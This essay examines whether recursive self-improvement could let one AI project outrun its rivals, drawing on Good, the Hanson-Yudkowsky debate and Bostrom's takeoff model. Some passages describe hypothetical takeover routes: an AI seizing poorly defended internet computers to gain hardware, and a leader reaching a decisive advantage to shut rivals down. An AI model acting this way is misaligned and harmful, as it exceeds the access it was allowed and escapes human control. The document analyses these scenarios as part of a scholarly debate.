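# How system architecture affects whether one AI project can pull ahead of rivals through recursive self-improvement

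## What it means for one AI project to pull ahead by improving itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, with or without humans taking part. When this feedback makes AI progress much faster than before, the result is usually called an intelligence explosion. Since 2008, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated whether a single project could use its own systems to improve so quickly that it leaves every rival behind. The debate has often focused on architecture, the overall design of an AI system, because a project that finds a much better design may have an advantage that its rivals cannot easily copy.

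### Good's argument and the step it takes for granted

The idea comes from a paragraph that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from that paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. From this, Good directly concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

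The steps before the conclusion follow from the definition, but the conclusion itself doesn't, because the ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better the next one will be. Suppose a system designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable. If the next gains are 5 percent and 2.5 percent, and they keep halving, the total gain levels off at a little over 20 percent. If each successor adds another 10 percent, capability grows exponentially. If the gains rise from 10 percent to 12 and then 14.4, and keep rising at that rate, capability grows faster than exponentially.

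These cases differ in what Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a system improves when it uses its improved ability to improve itself again. The philosopher David Chalmers had already named the middle case the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's conclusion requires at least a proportional increase, but he doesn't argue for one in his paragraph.

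Three years earlier, Good (1962) had made an optimistic claim about returns in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He guessed that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, a small percentage more money would buy them a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

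Two terms from economics, elasticity and diminishing returns, make the doubt about Good's step more precise. The elasticity of an output to an input is the percentage change in the output caused by a one percent change in the input, with other inputs fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows as the square root of the input, so a laboratory that quadruples its researchers and changes nothing else doubles its rate of discovery. This is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of input adds less than the one before. Returns can diminish much faster. Yudkowsky notes that in chess, exponentially more computing power for an unchanged program brings only a linear rise in playing strength. If each doubling added 50 rating points, a gain of 100 points would take four times the computing power, and a gain of 500 points would take more than a thousand times.

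*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of growth models to identify two reasons Good's intelligence explosion might not occur. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the feedback loop may stall for lack of an input that better AI does not supply, such as human judgement, chips or data.

### Acceleration, speed and who keeps the gains

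Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, as Cunningham and colleagues complain. In the widest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, such as a hammer that a smith uses to make hammers. In the narrowest sense, which Favaro and Clark proposed in 2026, it covers only technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

Some definitions of self-improvement settle in advance whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Yudkowsky objects to one from Mahoney, under which an isolated program improves itself only if it increases its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that could produce it). This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But a system can invent powerful technology without increasing it, so the proof doesn't limit a real-world explosion. Yudkowsky instead counts a system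 as improving itself if it rewrites its code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money for more server time.

On any of these definitions, whether progress accelerates, how fast it goes, and whether one project keeps the gains are separate questions. People often make a case about one and assume they have settled the other two.

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems alone can keep speeding up progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a mathematical extreme in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Most people in the debate use the phrase more loosely, as did Good, who in 1962 used "explosive" to mean only a development far faster than any science had yet seen.

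A process can sustain itself and still be slow. Yudkowsky's example is the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, barely enough to keep the reaction growing, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The doubling times differ because of the generation time, which for AI is the time between one improved system and the next one it helps build.

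Takeoffs also differ in who gains. A local takeoff is a rapid rise in capability inside one project, which leaves all others far behind. In a distributed takeoff, many projects share the rapid rise because they copy, buy and sell each other's advances. Good's paragraph describes a machine that surpasses humans but does not mention rival machines. In 1962 he had supposed that if the first two machines arose in America and Russia, they would presumably decide to connect themselves into one machine.

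*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects exchanges in which the two often talk past each other on this point. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky protested that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, kept switching between denying that a huge jump in ability was possible and denying that one project would make it alone. A little later, Hanson told a questioner, "It's about how local that rate of change might start." He did not dispute that change could be fast. In earlier work, he had predicted that machine minds would make the world economy double in a month to a year.

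Increasing returns to knowledge also don't produce a runaway leader by themselves. Yudkowsky observes that China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge others had produced. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, but no useful human genes ever spread to chimpanzees.

The speed of improvement still affects the size of a lead. Suppose two projects are on the same path, one seven days behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.3 percent ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. In the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected a rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", which fits with his leaning toward a single winner. The factor of 128 assumes, though, that the follower cannot buy or copy the leader's work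 during that week.

### Architecture and content

In the debate of 2008 to 2014, architecture meant the organisation of a whole mind or program. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the debate book, Hanson defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its small modular ones. Content includes the many facts, skills, routines and data that a system holds. Hanson compared intelligence to New York. A city with better-planned roads and subways on an empty site would attract few people, because most of what makes New York valuable has accumulated there. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a single machine with inputs and outputs whose design largely determines how well it runs.

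The distinction mattered so much because the team in the disputed scenario starts with no advantage in content, so any lead has to come from the design of its system. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's account of the scenario, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its AI system. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, therefore said the crux was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He did not count the advantages that any program has over a brain, such as silicon hardware and self-modifying code, because every competing team has those too.

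Machine-learning engineers use "architecture" more narrowly, for the arrangement of a neural network: what each layer computes and how signals pass between layers. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which underlies most large language models, is an architecture in this sense. The closest equivalent to content is the billions of numerical weights set during training. A new training method can change how the system learns without changing the Transformer, so it counts as a change of architecture only in the older sense. Measurements of how much the Transformer improved performance therefore address only part of what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" but left the principles of later designs for the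 machines to work out.

Issawiki's *Architecture*, a wiki page on how the debaters used the word, collects cases where it is hard to apply. A short, simple learning algorithm may need enormous amounts of computing power and experience before it is good at anything, and the model it learns may be full of untidy detail. The page therefore separates the learning algorithm from the learned model. Under this division, how a system learns is architecture, what it has learned is content, and chips and raw data are inputs to both.

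In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that if an improved design consists of a million little pieces, he would call most of it content. That usage makes the claim that architecture contributes little nearly true by definition. It is safer to ask how large single improvements are, whatever they are called.

### Four ways in which architecture could matter to a lead

In 2008, Hanson listed fifteen factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. Some concern system design, while several others, such as unequal resources and antitrust law, do not. Yudkowsky's 2013 report adds two opposite scenarios, one extremely local and one extremely global. Together, the list and the report suggest four ways a system's architecture could help one project pull ahead.

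How far one project can pull ahead depends partly on how much a single discovery improves its system. The more a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson calls "lumpy design," the more competitors differ. Suppose AI systems will become a hundred times more efficient. If the whole gain comes from one discovery, the project that makes it is a hundred times more efficient than its rivals until one of them makes it too. If it comes from a hundred equal percentage gains, each is about 4.7 percent, and a project three steps ahead leads by about 15 percent.

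Designs differ in how well they use more hardware. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, the leading system has an architecture clean enough to spread over more machines and still work as one system. In his global scenario, a large system has to split into parts with their own goals because it lacks internal bandwidth. With ten times the chips, a design whose output has an elasticity of 0.5 to hardware produces about 3 times as much, while one with an elasticity of 0.9 produces about 8 times as much.

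An AI developer can use more hardware for different jobs. Training compute produces the final model, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs trained models, including any that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. A company that split 10,000 research chips this way would have 1,000 for the final model and 9,000 for experiments. If it moved 2,000 of the experiment chips to running AI researchers, it would have more ideas to test but only 7,000 chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much inference compute goes into research.

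*How long each round of improvement takes.* Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. A system that can rewrite its own software doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. If each round improves capability by 20 percent, a project that completes four rounds in a year roughly doubles its capability, while a rival that completes one gains only 20 percent. A design that lets a running system be improved without training a new one from scratch would shorten each round.

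*How easily rivals can adopt the improvement.* Hanson listed information leaks and shared standards as forces that close gaps. The two reinforce each other because a leaked trick is more useful to a rival whose system resembles the leader's. An advance that helps rivals is called a spillover. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, architectures are so diverse that a project finds it easier to have its AI relearn a dataset than to import what another AI has learned from it. In his global scenario, the systems are alike enough to trade skills and code freely. An unusual architecture protects a project's discoveries but also keeps it from using everyone else's. Hanson gives the example of a programming language with few users, which accumulates improvements slowly.

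### Chronology, 2008 to 2026

Cunningham and colleagues cite most of the works from 2017 on.

- 2008: Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.
- 2010: David Chalmers; Anders Sandberg.
- 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.
- 2013: Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*; the collected Hanson–Yudkowsky debate.
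- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, which Brundage (2015) reviewed the following year.
- 2016: Hanson, *The Age of Em*.
- 2017: Philippe Aghion and colleagues.
- 2018: Paul Christiano.
- 2023: Tom Davidson.
- 2025: Daniel Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu; Anson Ho and Whitfill.
- 2026: Favaro and Clark; Chan and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues (September).

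## The case that a single project could run away from the rest

Yudkowsky made the fullest case for a local takeoff, first in the 2008 debate and then in his 2013 report. He claims that a system that uses its intelligence to improve itself makes large gains quickly, and that those gains stay inside the project that made them. He argues at length for the first claim and treats the second largely as its consequence, so most of the case depends on how large the gains are.

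### The nuclear pile and the three cases of k

Yudkowsky takes his vocabulary from Fermi's reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Each added layer of uranium raised k, because a neutron then passed more uranium before it escaped. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered it. If k is 0.9, one stray neutron leads to ten in total, counting itself, and if k is 0.99, it leads to a hundred. At one or above, the total has no limit. The team pulled the last rod out in steps, and while k stayed below one, the neutron level rose after each step and then settled. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, he predicted that the level would keep climbing, and it did until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

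A small change to the pile had made a difference in kind. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI, or a population of AIs, could cross a similar threshold, but he doesn't offer the pile as evidence that one will. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57, but nobody understands thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

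If k is below one, self-improvement stalls. For example, a system that does w units of work on itself might gain only the natural logarithm of w, so 1,000 units of work would yield a gain of about 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work would raise the gain to only 6.915, and a third round would raise it by less than 0.00001. In that case, engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve little more than one, and the machine might not be worth its cost.

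With k slightly above one, AI progress resembles the growth of the world economy, in which people keep reinvesting what they have learned and output grows roughly exponentially. AIs do a rising share of the work and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of that growth. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

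The explosion requires short rounds of reinvestment as well as a k far above one, so Yudkowsky imagines an AI that starts with quick improvements, such as rewriting its own software or renting more servers. An investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year, so it is better than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. In his scenario, by the time the quick gains run out, the AI is clever enough to design proteins, use them to build molecular factories, and make far faster computers.

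This scenario has four premises. The AI must gain a lot by doing computer science better than its makers did. It must find those gains on computers that already exist. The gains must continue until it is far ahead of humans, and it must then be able to turn thinking into physical power. Yudkowsky supports the first three with evidence from evolution and psychology. For the fourth he mostly tells a plausible story, in which the turning point is the AI's ability to predict protein structures. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program from DeepMind, largely solved that problem for single proteins. It did not improve itself, and no molecular factories followed. This counts against treating protein prediction as the turning point, though a much more capable system might still find another route to physical power.

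### Why he expects no middle course

A k that stays just above one would give a gradual takeoff, but Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely (*Hard Takeoff*, 2008). An investor who spends the interest on a bond gets the same sum every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. Yudkowsky expects a similar change once an AI's output feeds back into the process that improves it. Small differences in returns would then compound, so progress should either die out or become very fast. Only a narrow range of returns, which he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole", would produce a pace that humans could comfortably follow.

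A reader of the post objected that compound growth can happen at any speed, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. The objection is right about the equation. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the premise that possible growth rates are spread very widely and nothing pulls them toward the human scale. He finds this premise natural but gives no distribution of growth rates to support it.

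In a 2008 exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson compared the argument to a bad business plan. A founder looks at many models of demand, finds that nearly all show either very slow or very fast growth, and concludes that investors should put in a million dollars for the chance of billions. Such investments hardly ever return billions, however many of the models allow for it. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law of diminishing returns forbids such growth. His answer shows that explosive growth is possible, but Hanson's complaint was that it is rare.

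### What would keep the gains inside one project

Even a very fast takeoff might lift many projects together. Yudkowsky therefore describes two extreme scenarios, which differ mainly on six points.

| | One project runs away | Many projects rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AIs | Designs differ too much for AIs to trade skills or code | Similar designs let AIs trade both freely |
| Secrecy | Leading projects keep most of their research to themselves | Projects sell most of their innovations |
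| Number of projects | Only a few lead | A great many take part |
| Source of the decisive gain | A basic algorithm that one project alone has | The AI economy as a whole, or published research |
| Growth onto more hardware | The AI remains one system with one set of goals | Large AIs split into parts with goals of their own |
| End of the curve | A late spike turns a small lead into a gulf | Followers catch up cheaply and leads stay small |

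In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would probably find it hard to trade what they know. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it. Even if they run the same source code, neither can use the other's thoughts until they have worked out which concepts match. If their designs differ, an improvement to one program's code may not apply to the other. He argued that AIs sophisticated enough to overcome these barriers could probably do AI research themselves, and that a takeoff should already have begun by then.

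He based this on the AI programs of the time, few of which had any parts in common, and said that anyone who expected this to change would have to argue for it. Designs have since become more alike. Most large language models are now Transformers, so a training method that works on one is at least worth trying on another. Matching concepts is still a problem when moving learned skills directly between separately trained networks, though companies have other ways to copy each other.

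**Secrecy and the number of projects.** Yudkowsky gives two models for secrecy: hedge funds, which hide their trading methods to protect their profits, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who did not immediately tell the world about fission chain reactions. In the global scenario, secrecy is unprofitable. The novelist Stephen King earns far more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than he would gain by keeping it to himself, and an AI might do the same with a new algorithm. Whether a project keeps a discovery secret therefore depends on how much it can do with it on its own. The number of projects also matters because, as Hanson noted in his list of factors, more competitors mean a smaller gap between the best and the second best.

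**An algorithm that nobody else has.** In the local scenario, one project crosses the critical line because of a basic improvement that it has not shared. As with the pile, the improvement needn't be large. Two projects with k values of 0.99 and 1.01 would look almost the same from outside, yet the first levels off while the second keeps growing. The small gap also helps the project that is behind, which needs to raise its k by only a little over 1 percent to keep growing too. The leader therefore has to keep its improvement secret until it is so far ahead that the rival's growth no longer matters.

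**Growth onto more hardware.** *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already thought of. It then rents a much larger cluster, or takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast (an elasticity of 0.25), which would still cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also have a larger effect because it would run on all the new machines, and this might raise k above one, as extra uranium did in the pile. The figures are guesses, but they show how a design that scales badly can still gain a lot from existing hardware.

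A runaway project would have to improve its AI faster than everyone else put together. Yudkowsky thinks this is easier than it sounds. Humanity performs about 10²⁶ operations a second, counting every synapse firing in seven billion brains, but few of those brains belong to scientists, and few scientists work on AI. They also sleep, must each learn the same material from scratch, and communicate only by speech and writing. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team that more than fifty thousand people joined at some point, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. Kasparov won, even though the team played far above the level of its best members.

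In a footnote, Yudkowsky adds that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussion, which weakens the example. A larger problem is that the argument is about an AI competing against human researchers, while a leading project's nearest rivals would have AIs almost as good as its own. Those AIs would also avoid most of the human inefficiencies.

With steady exponential growth, a project that is seven days ahead of a rival stays ahead by the same percentage. The percentage lead widens only if the growth rate rises. Suppose a project's capability is inversely proportional to the number of days it has left before some breakthrough. With 100 days to go, the leader is 7 percent more capable than a rival that has 107. With 7 days to go, it is twice as capable, and with one day to go, eight times as capable. In Yudkowsky's scenario, this acceleration comes when the AI reaches superintelligence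 or masters molecular engineering, and the leader could then shut its rivals down or stop them from growing. Bostrom calls the result a "singleton", a world with one decision-maker at the top.

### Why high returns would override the other conditions

A local takeoff would be unlikely if it needed all six conditions in the table. For example, if each had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all six would hold only about 12 percent of the time. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by arguing that high enough returns make the other conditions unnecessary. He illustrates this with a case he says is too extreme for even him to believe, in which a simple trick gives an AI superintelligence and molecular technology within five seconds. No rival is likely to find the same trick in the same five seconds, regardless of how many rivals there are or what architectures they use. The AI also has no reason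 to sell the trick. If another AI offered a billion dollars for it after one second, the first AI would still gain far more by keeping it secret for the remaining four.

The logic is sound, and it means that who keeps the gains depends on whether the leader can get out of reach before a rival finds, steals or copies what it has. If the leader needs only five seconds, it will obviously succeed. If it needs two years, it has to keep its secrets and stay ahead for all of that time, and the conditions in the table matter again. Yudkowsky doesn't say where between these the outcome changes.

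He leans toward the local scenario, mostly because he expects very high returns, and to a lesser degree because AI designs were so varied when he wrote. But he also reports that chess programs improved faster once their developers began to publish the source code. That evidence and Hanson's argument that successful techniques would reduce the variety of designs led him to treat the global scenario as "not completely unthinkable". He adds that if the balance between the two scenarios is close, policy could decide the outcome, for instance by giving one well-intentioned project more money and computing power than the rest.

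People would not necessarily do better in the global scenario. AIs could trade improvements with each other, but a new algorithm for thinking can't run on a human brain. Yudkowsky compares humanity in that world to a country that bans all foreign investment and can stay poor for as long as the ban lasts.

### The evidence from evolution

So the case needs an independent reason to think returns are high, and Yudkowsky looks for it in the history of hominids, the line of species that led to modern humans. Natural selection is unreliable and slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, that takes about 768 generations in a population of a hundred thousand. Yet selection turned *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early hominid, into *Homo sapiens* in about five million years.

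Yudkowsky's first piece of evidence is that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. It would be far larger if every step up in intelligence had required ten times the hardware. This counts against the view that an AI must always need exponentially more computing power for each further gain. Yudkowsky concedes that it is weak evidence about the returns to size alone, because the brain's organisation improved as well. Hanson replied in 2008 that a factor of four was "far from sufficient" to rule out diminishing returns.

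A more careful version of the argument is based on energy use. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same thinking on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. Over hominid history brains grew instead, so at least some of the improvements in how they worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total. Better design and more hardware therefore raised each other's value, though the energy argument doesn't show by how much.

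Yudkowsky also argues from the timing of human evolution that brains did not become much harder to improve as they got better. If they had, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from Australopithecus to *Homo erectus*. Instead, the earlier step took about 3.2 million years and the later one about 1.8 million. He admits that these three markers are arbitrary, and relies more on the general record of brain sizes, tools and campfires, which looks to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress.

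Selection may also have focused increasingly on brains as competition between hominids came to depend on them. Progress could then have kept its pace because more selection pressure went into brains, without each unit of pressure achieving more than before. Yudkowsky accepts this and takes the record to support steady returns rather than rising ones, but he doesn't think it leaves much room for sharply falling returns. If the typical advantage of a mutation had dropped from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, its chance of spreading would have fallen to 0.6 percent and the time it needed to spread would have risen to about 7,700 generations, so the brain would almost have stopped evolving.

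*Homo erectus* never used its intelligence to redesign its own brain. Natural selection improved that brain from outside at a limited rate, and progress was steady. An AI that improves itself gets better at doing so as it becomes more capable, so the same curve of difficulty should produce accelerating progress. This inference is the centre of Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion. It assumes that the difficulty an AI faces rises no more steeply than the difficulty evolution faced. He defends the assumption by pointing out that engineers can plan. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless to an animal, while an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and then build it.

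The comparison with chimpanzees is relevant to the second claim, that the gains stay in one place. With diminishing returns, a leader slows down and others catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has displaced the rest by being far more poisonous. In intelligence, one species did pull far ahead, while chimpanzees never developed even a simple language. Yudkowsky says that hominids "fell up the stairs," meaning that one improvement made the next more useful, while chimpanzees never took the first step. Chimpanzees also couldn't borrow the later improvements, because genes did not cross between the two lineages.

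Hanson drew a different lesson from the same history. The barrier between species stopped chimpanzees from acquiring what hominids had, but people can imitate each other. Farming and industry spread partly by imitation, so the first farmers and the first industrial nations gained much less over everyone else than hominids had gained over chimpanzees. Hanson asked what would stop innovations from spreading between AIs, and called this the key point that Yudkowsky had yet to argue clearly. Yudkowsky's answer was the incompatibility of AI designs. The chimpanzee example therefore supports a local takeoff only so far as the barriers between AI projects resemble those between species. (Hanson also doubts that a mind's abilities come from a few general improvements, since he thinks they come from a great many separate modules.)

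### Three objections to the evolutionary argument

Humans may owe most of their success to culture, the ability to pass knowledge on. A single human without language or inherited knowledge might not greatly outperform a chimpanzee. A species can gain this ability only once, so if culture explains the rise of humans, that rise doesn't show that better brains bring large gains again and again.

Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed the threshold of sharing knowledge. AIs could copy whole skills from one mind to another, or run thousands of duplicates of their best researcher. The printing press also brought large gains long after speech and writing, which suggests that the first step was not worth nearly everything. He acknowledges that going from no shared knowledge to a little may still be worth more than going from a little to a lot, and that growth records can hardly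 settle the question. If the culture objection is right that most human power comes from a common stock of knowledge, a project that cuts itself off from that stock loses a great deal.

A separate objection is that evolution selects for reproductive success rather than technology. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution had hardly optimised chimpanzees for making and using technology, so the leap to humans may show only what happens when selection starts to favour an ability it had barely favoured before. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the beginning, so they should see smoother progress.

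Ten years earlier, *Hard Takeoff* had allowed for something similar. It said that if the last change on the way to humans was in motivation, such as greater curiosity, then AI should show no matching leap and should be useful at earlier stages than hominids were. Yudkowsky's report also grants that reproductive fitness is an imperfect measure of thinking. Von Neumann had only one child, and where mates compete for the cleverest partner, a slight edge in intelligence can raise fitness disproportionately. Yudkowsky considers these effects too small to hide steeply diminishing returns. That may be right, but it doesn't refute Christiano's point, because gains can be large overall and still arrive gradually.

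The last objection is that the evidence may be biased by who is able to observe it. Even if intelligence hardly ever evolves, all observers will live on planets where it did, and its evolution might look easier to them than it was. Yudkowsky explains the effect with burglars who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. Very few succeed. Those who do will on average have spent no longer on a lock that usually takes a hundred hours than on one that usually takes ten, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. By the same reasoning, the very improbable steps in the history of life should be spread roughly evenly across it.

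This correction helps Yudkowsky's argument more than it hurts it. The first complex cells and then the first multicellular organisms each took about a billion years to evolve, so they could be improbable steps. Evolution from Australopithecus to humans took about half of one percent as long, which is probably too short for such a step. An improbable step could still have come earlier, before the first mouse-like animals, but Yudkowsky expects that engineers could get past it. The correction applies only under some theories of how to reason about such observations, and it doesn't answer the objections from culture and selection.

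Yudkowsky calls his arguments informal and ends his report by proposing further research. He suggests that people on each side should write down the growth curves they have in mind, say which ones history rules out, and see what the rest predict. He has an opinion on whether a takeoff would be local or global, but he lists this among the questions on which he would value a formal argument.

### Bostrom's version

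Bostrom generalized the case in *Superintelligence*. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (its resistance to being improved), or dI/dt = O/R.

At first, human researchers supply the effort to improve the system. As the system gets better, it contributes more, until it reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, beyond which most of its further improvement comes from its own work. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort, and the system supplies one unit for every unit of its intelligence. The crossover comes when its intelligence reaches 100 and the total effort is 200. When its intelligence reaches 1,000, the total is 1,100, and people supply only about 9% of it.

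What happens after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. If it stays constant, intelligence grows roughly exponentially. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and improvement continues at a steady pace. If it rises with the square of intelligence, progress slows even though the system is doing nearly all the work of improving itself. Passing the crossover therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, any more than meeting Good's definition did. Bostrom also has no measure of intelligence that would put real numbers into the formula, so it is useful for organising the argument but not for making predictions.

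Bostrom gives two reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that the system would be easy to improve. There may be far more computing power in the world than the first capable system needs, and there is a great deal of written knowledge for it to absorb. A participant in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the chapter, found this part weak. The participant objected that both reserves can be used only once and that AI developers had probably drawn on them already. Progress in hardware also helps every software project, so it doesn't set AI apart. On this reading, the argument for a fast takeoff depends on an enormous rise in optimization power, in which people pour resources into a promising project until it is big enough to drive most of its own improvement, and self-improvement then increases the power further. The objection is stronger now,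 because companies already train their models on much of the text on the internet and on very large numbers of chips, which leaves a new system less unused text and computing power than Bostrom supposed in 2014.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration matters in his argument because it affects whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A project that is six months ahead and needs a week will finish before anyone else has started. If it needs five years, its rivals will be in their own takeoffs for the last four and a half. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws the same contrast. In a slow takeoff,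 competition among many companies and governments shapes the outcome, whereas a fast one comes with little warning.

However, speed alone does not give the leader a decisive advantage. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* breaks Bostrom's reasoning into premises and separates the decisive advantage from the premise that someone will build superintelligence. The advantage requires that rivals cannot copy the system during the takeoff, and that its intelligence gives it real power over people who already have armies, factories and laws. A project could reach the crossover without meeting either condition. The new optimization power also may not belong to one project. If a developer sells access to its system, as the leading AI companies now do, rivals can use it in their own research, and several projects may pass the crossover with its help.

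## The case that progress stays spread across many projects

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Hanson read it and a few dozen reviews, and found that hardly anyone raised his main doubt. He accepted that machines would one day beat people at nearly every mental task, and that the world economy might then grow much faster. But he doubted that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could get there alone within a few weeks. Since everyone else is already trying hard to innovate, he asked what would let one small project do it faster than the rest of the world combined.

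Hanson argues that self-improvement is not enough to put one project ahead, because better software helps anyone who has it write more software. Suppose a project employs one in a thousand of the world's AI researchers, and new tools double what each researcher can do. If anyone can buy the tools, everyone's output doubles and the project still does a thousandth of the work. To match the rest of the world's output, the project would need private tools that made its researchers 999 times as productive as everyone else's.

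In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson also pointed to the size of the jump. The AI starts out less capable than one human and ends up more capable than all of humanity, a rise of about ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings. For all of them to fit into three weeks, each doubling can last only about 15 hours, while the world economy takes about 15 years to double.

### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

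Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools. A lathe can make parts for a better drill, which can then make parts for a better lathe. Where such loops are short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the whole set may improve quickly for a while. Hanson thinks these bursts usually end soon, and counts only three in human history that greatly raised the growth rate of the world economy.

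Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that plans to spend millions pushing a promising set of tools through a burst of mutual improvement. It would sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements, using them only to make its own developers more productive. Once its costs were low enough, it would suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an advance on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and that even one as large as farming would not be enough.

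Hanson's real-world example is Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on this plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. If a head start on a self-improving technology were enough, the team should have had a chance of taking over much of the economy, but its tools had not made it extraordinarily productive even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have seen modern software, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

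Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's inventions did too little to help his team invent the next ones. The mouse gave his engineers a new tool but didn't change their brains, which did the inventing. In Yudkowsky's account of history, growth speeds up most when the process that makes improvements itself changes, as it would in an AI that rewrites its own code. Rival AI projects would share this advantage over Engelbart's team.

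Hanson also checked this account against the record of past growth. If changes to the improving process matter most, growth should have sped up far more with the first humans than with farming or industry. By his figures, though, the three increases were of similar size, and he attributes all three mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. He calls this evidence useful but weak, which seems right for a sample of three. Yudkowsky complained that people in such arguments each pick a favourite comparison and refuse to give it up.

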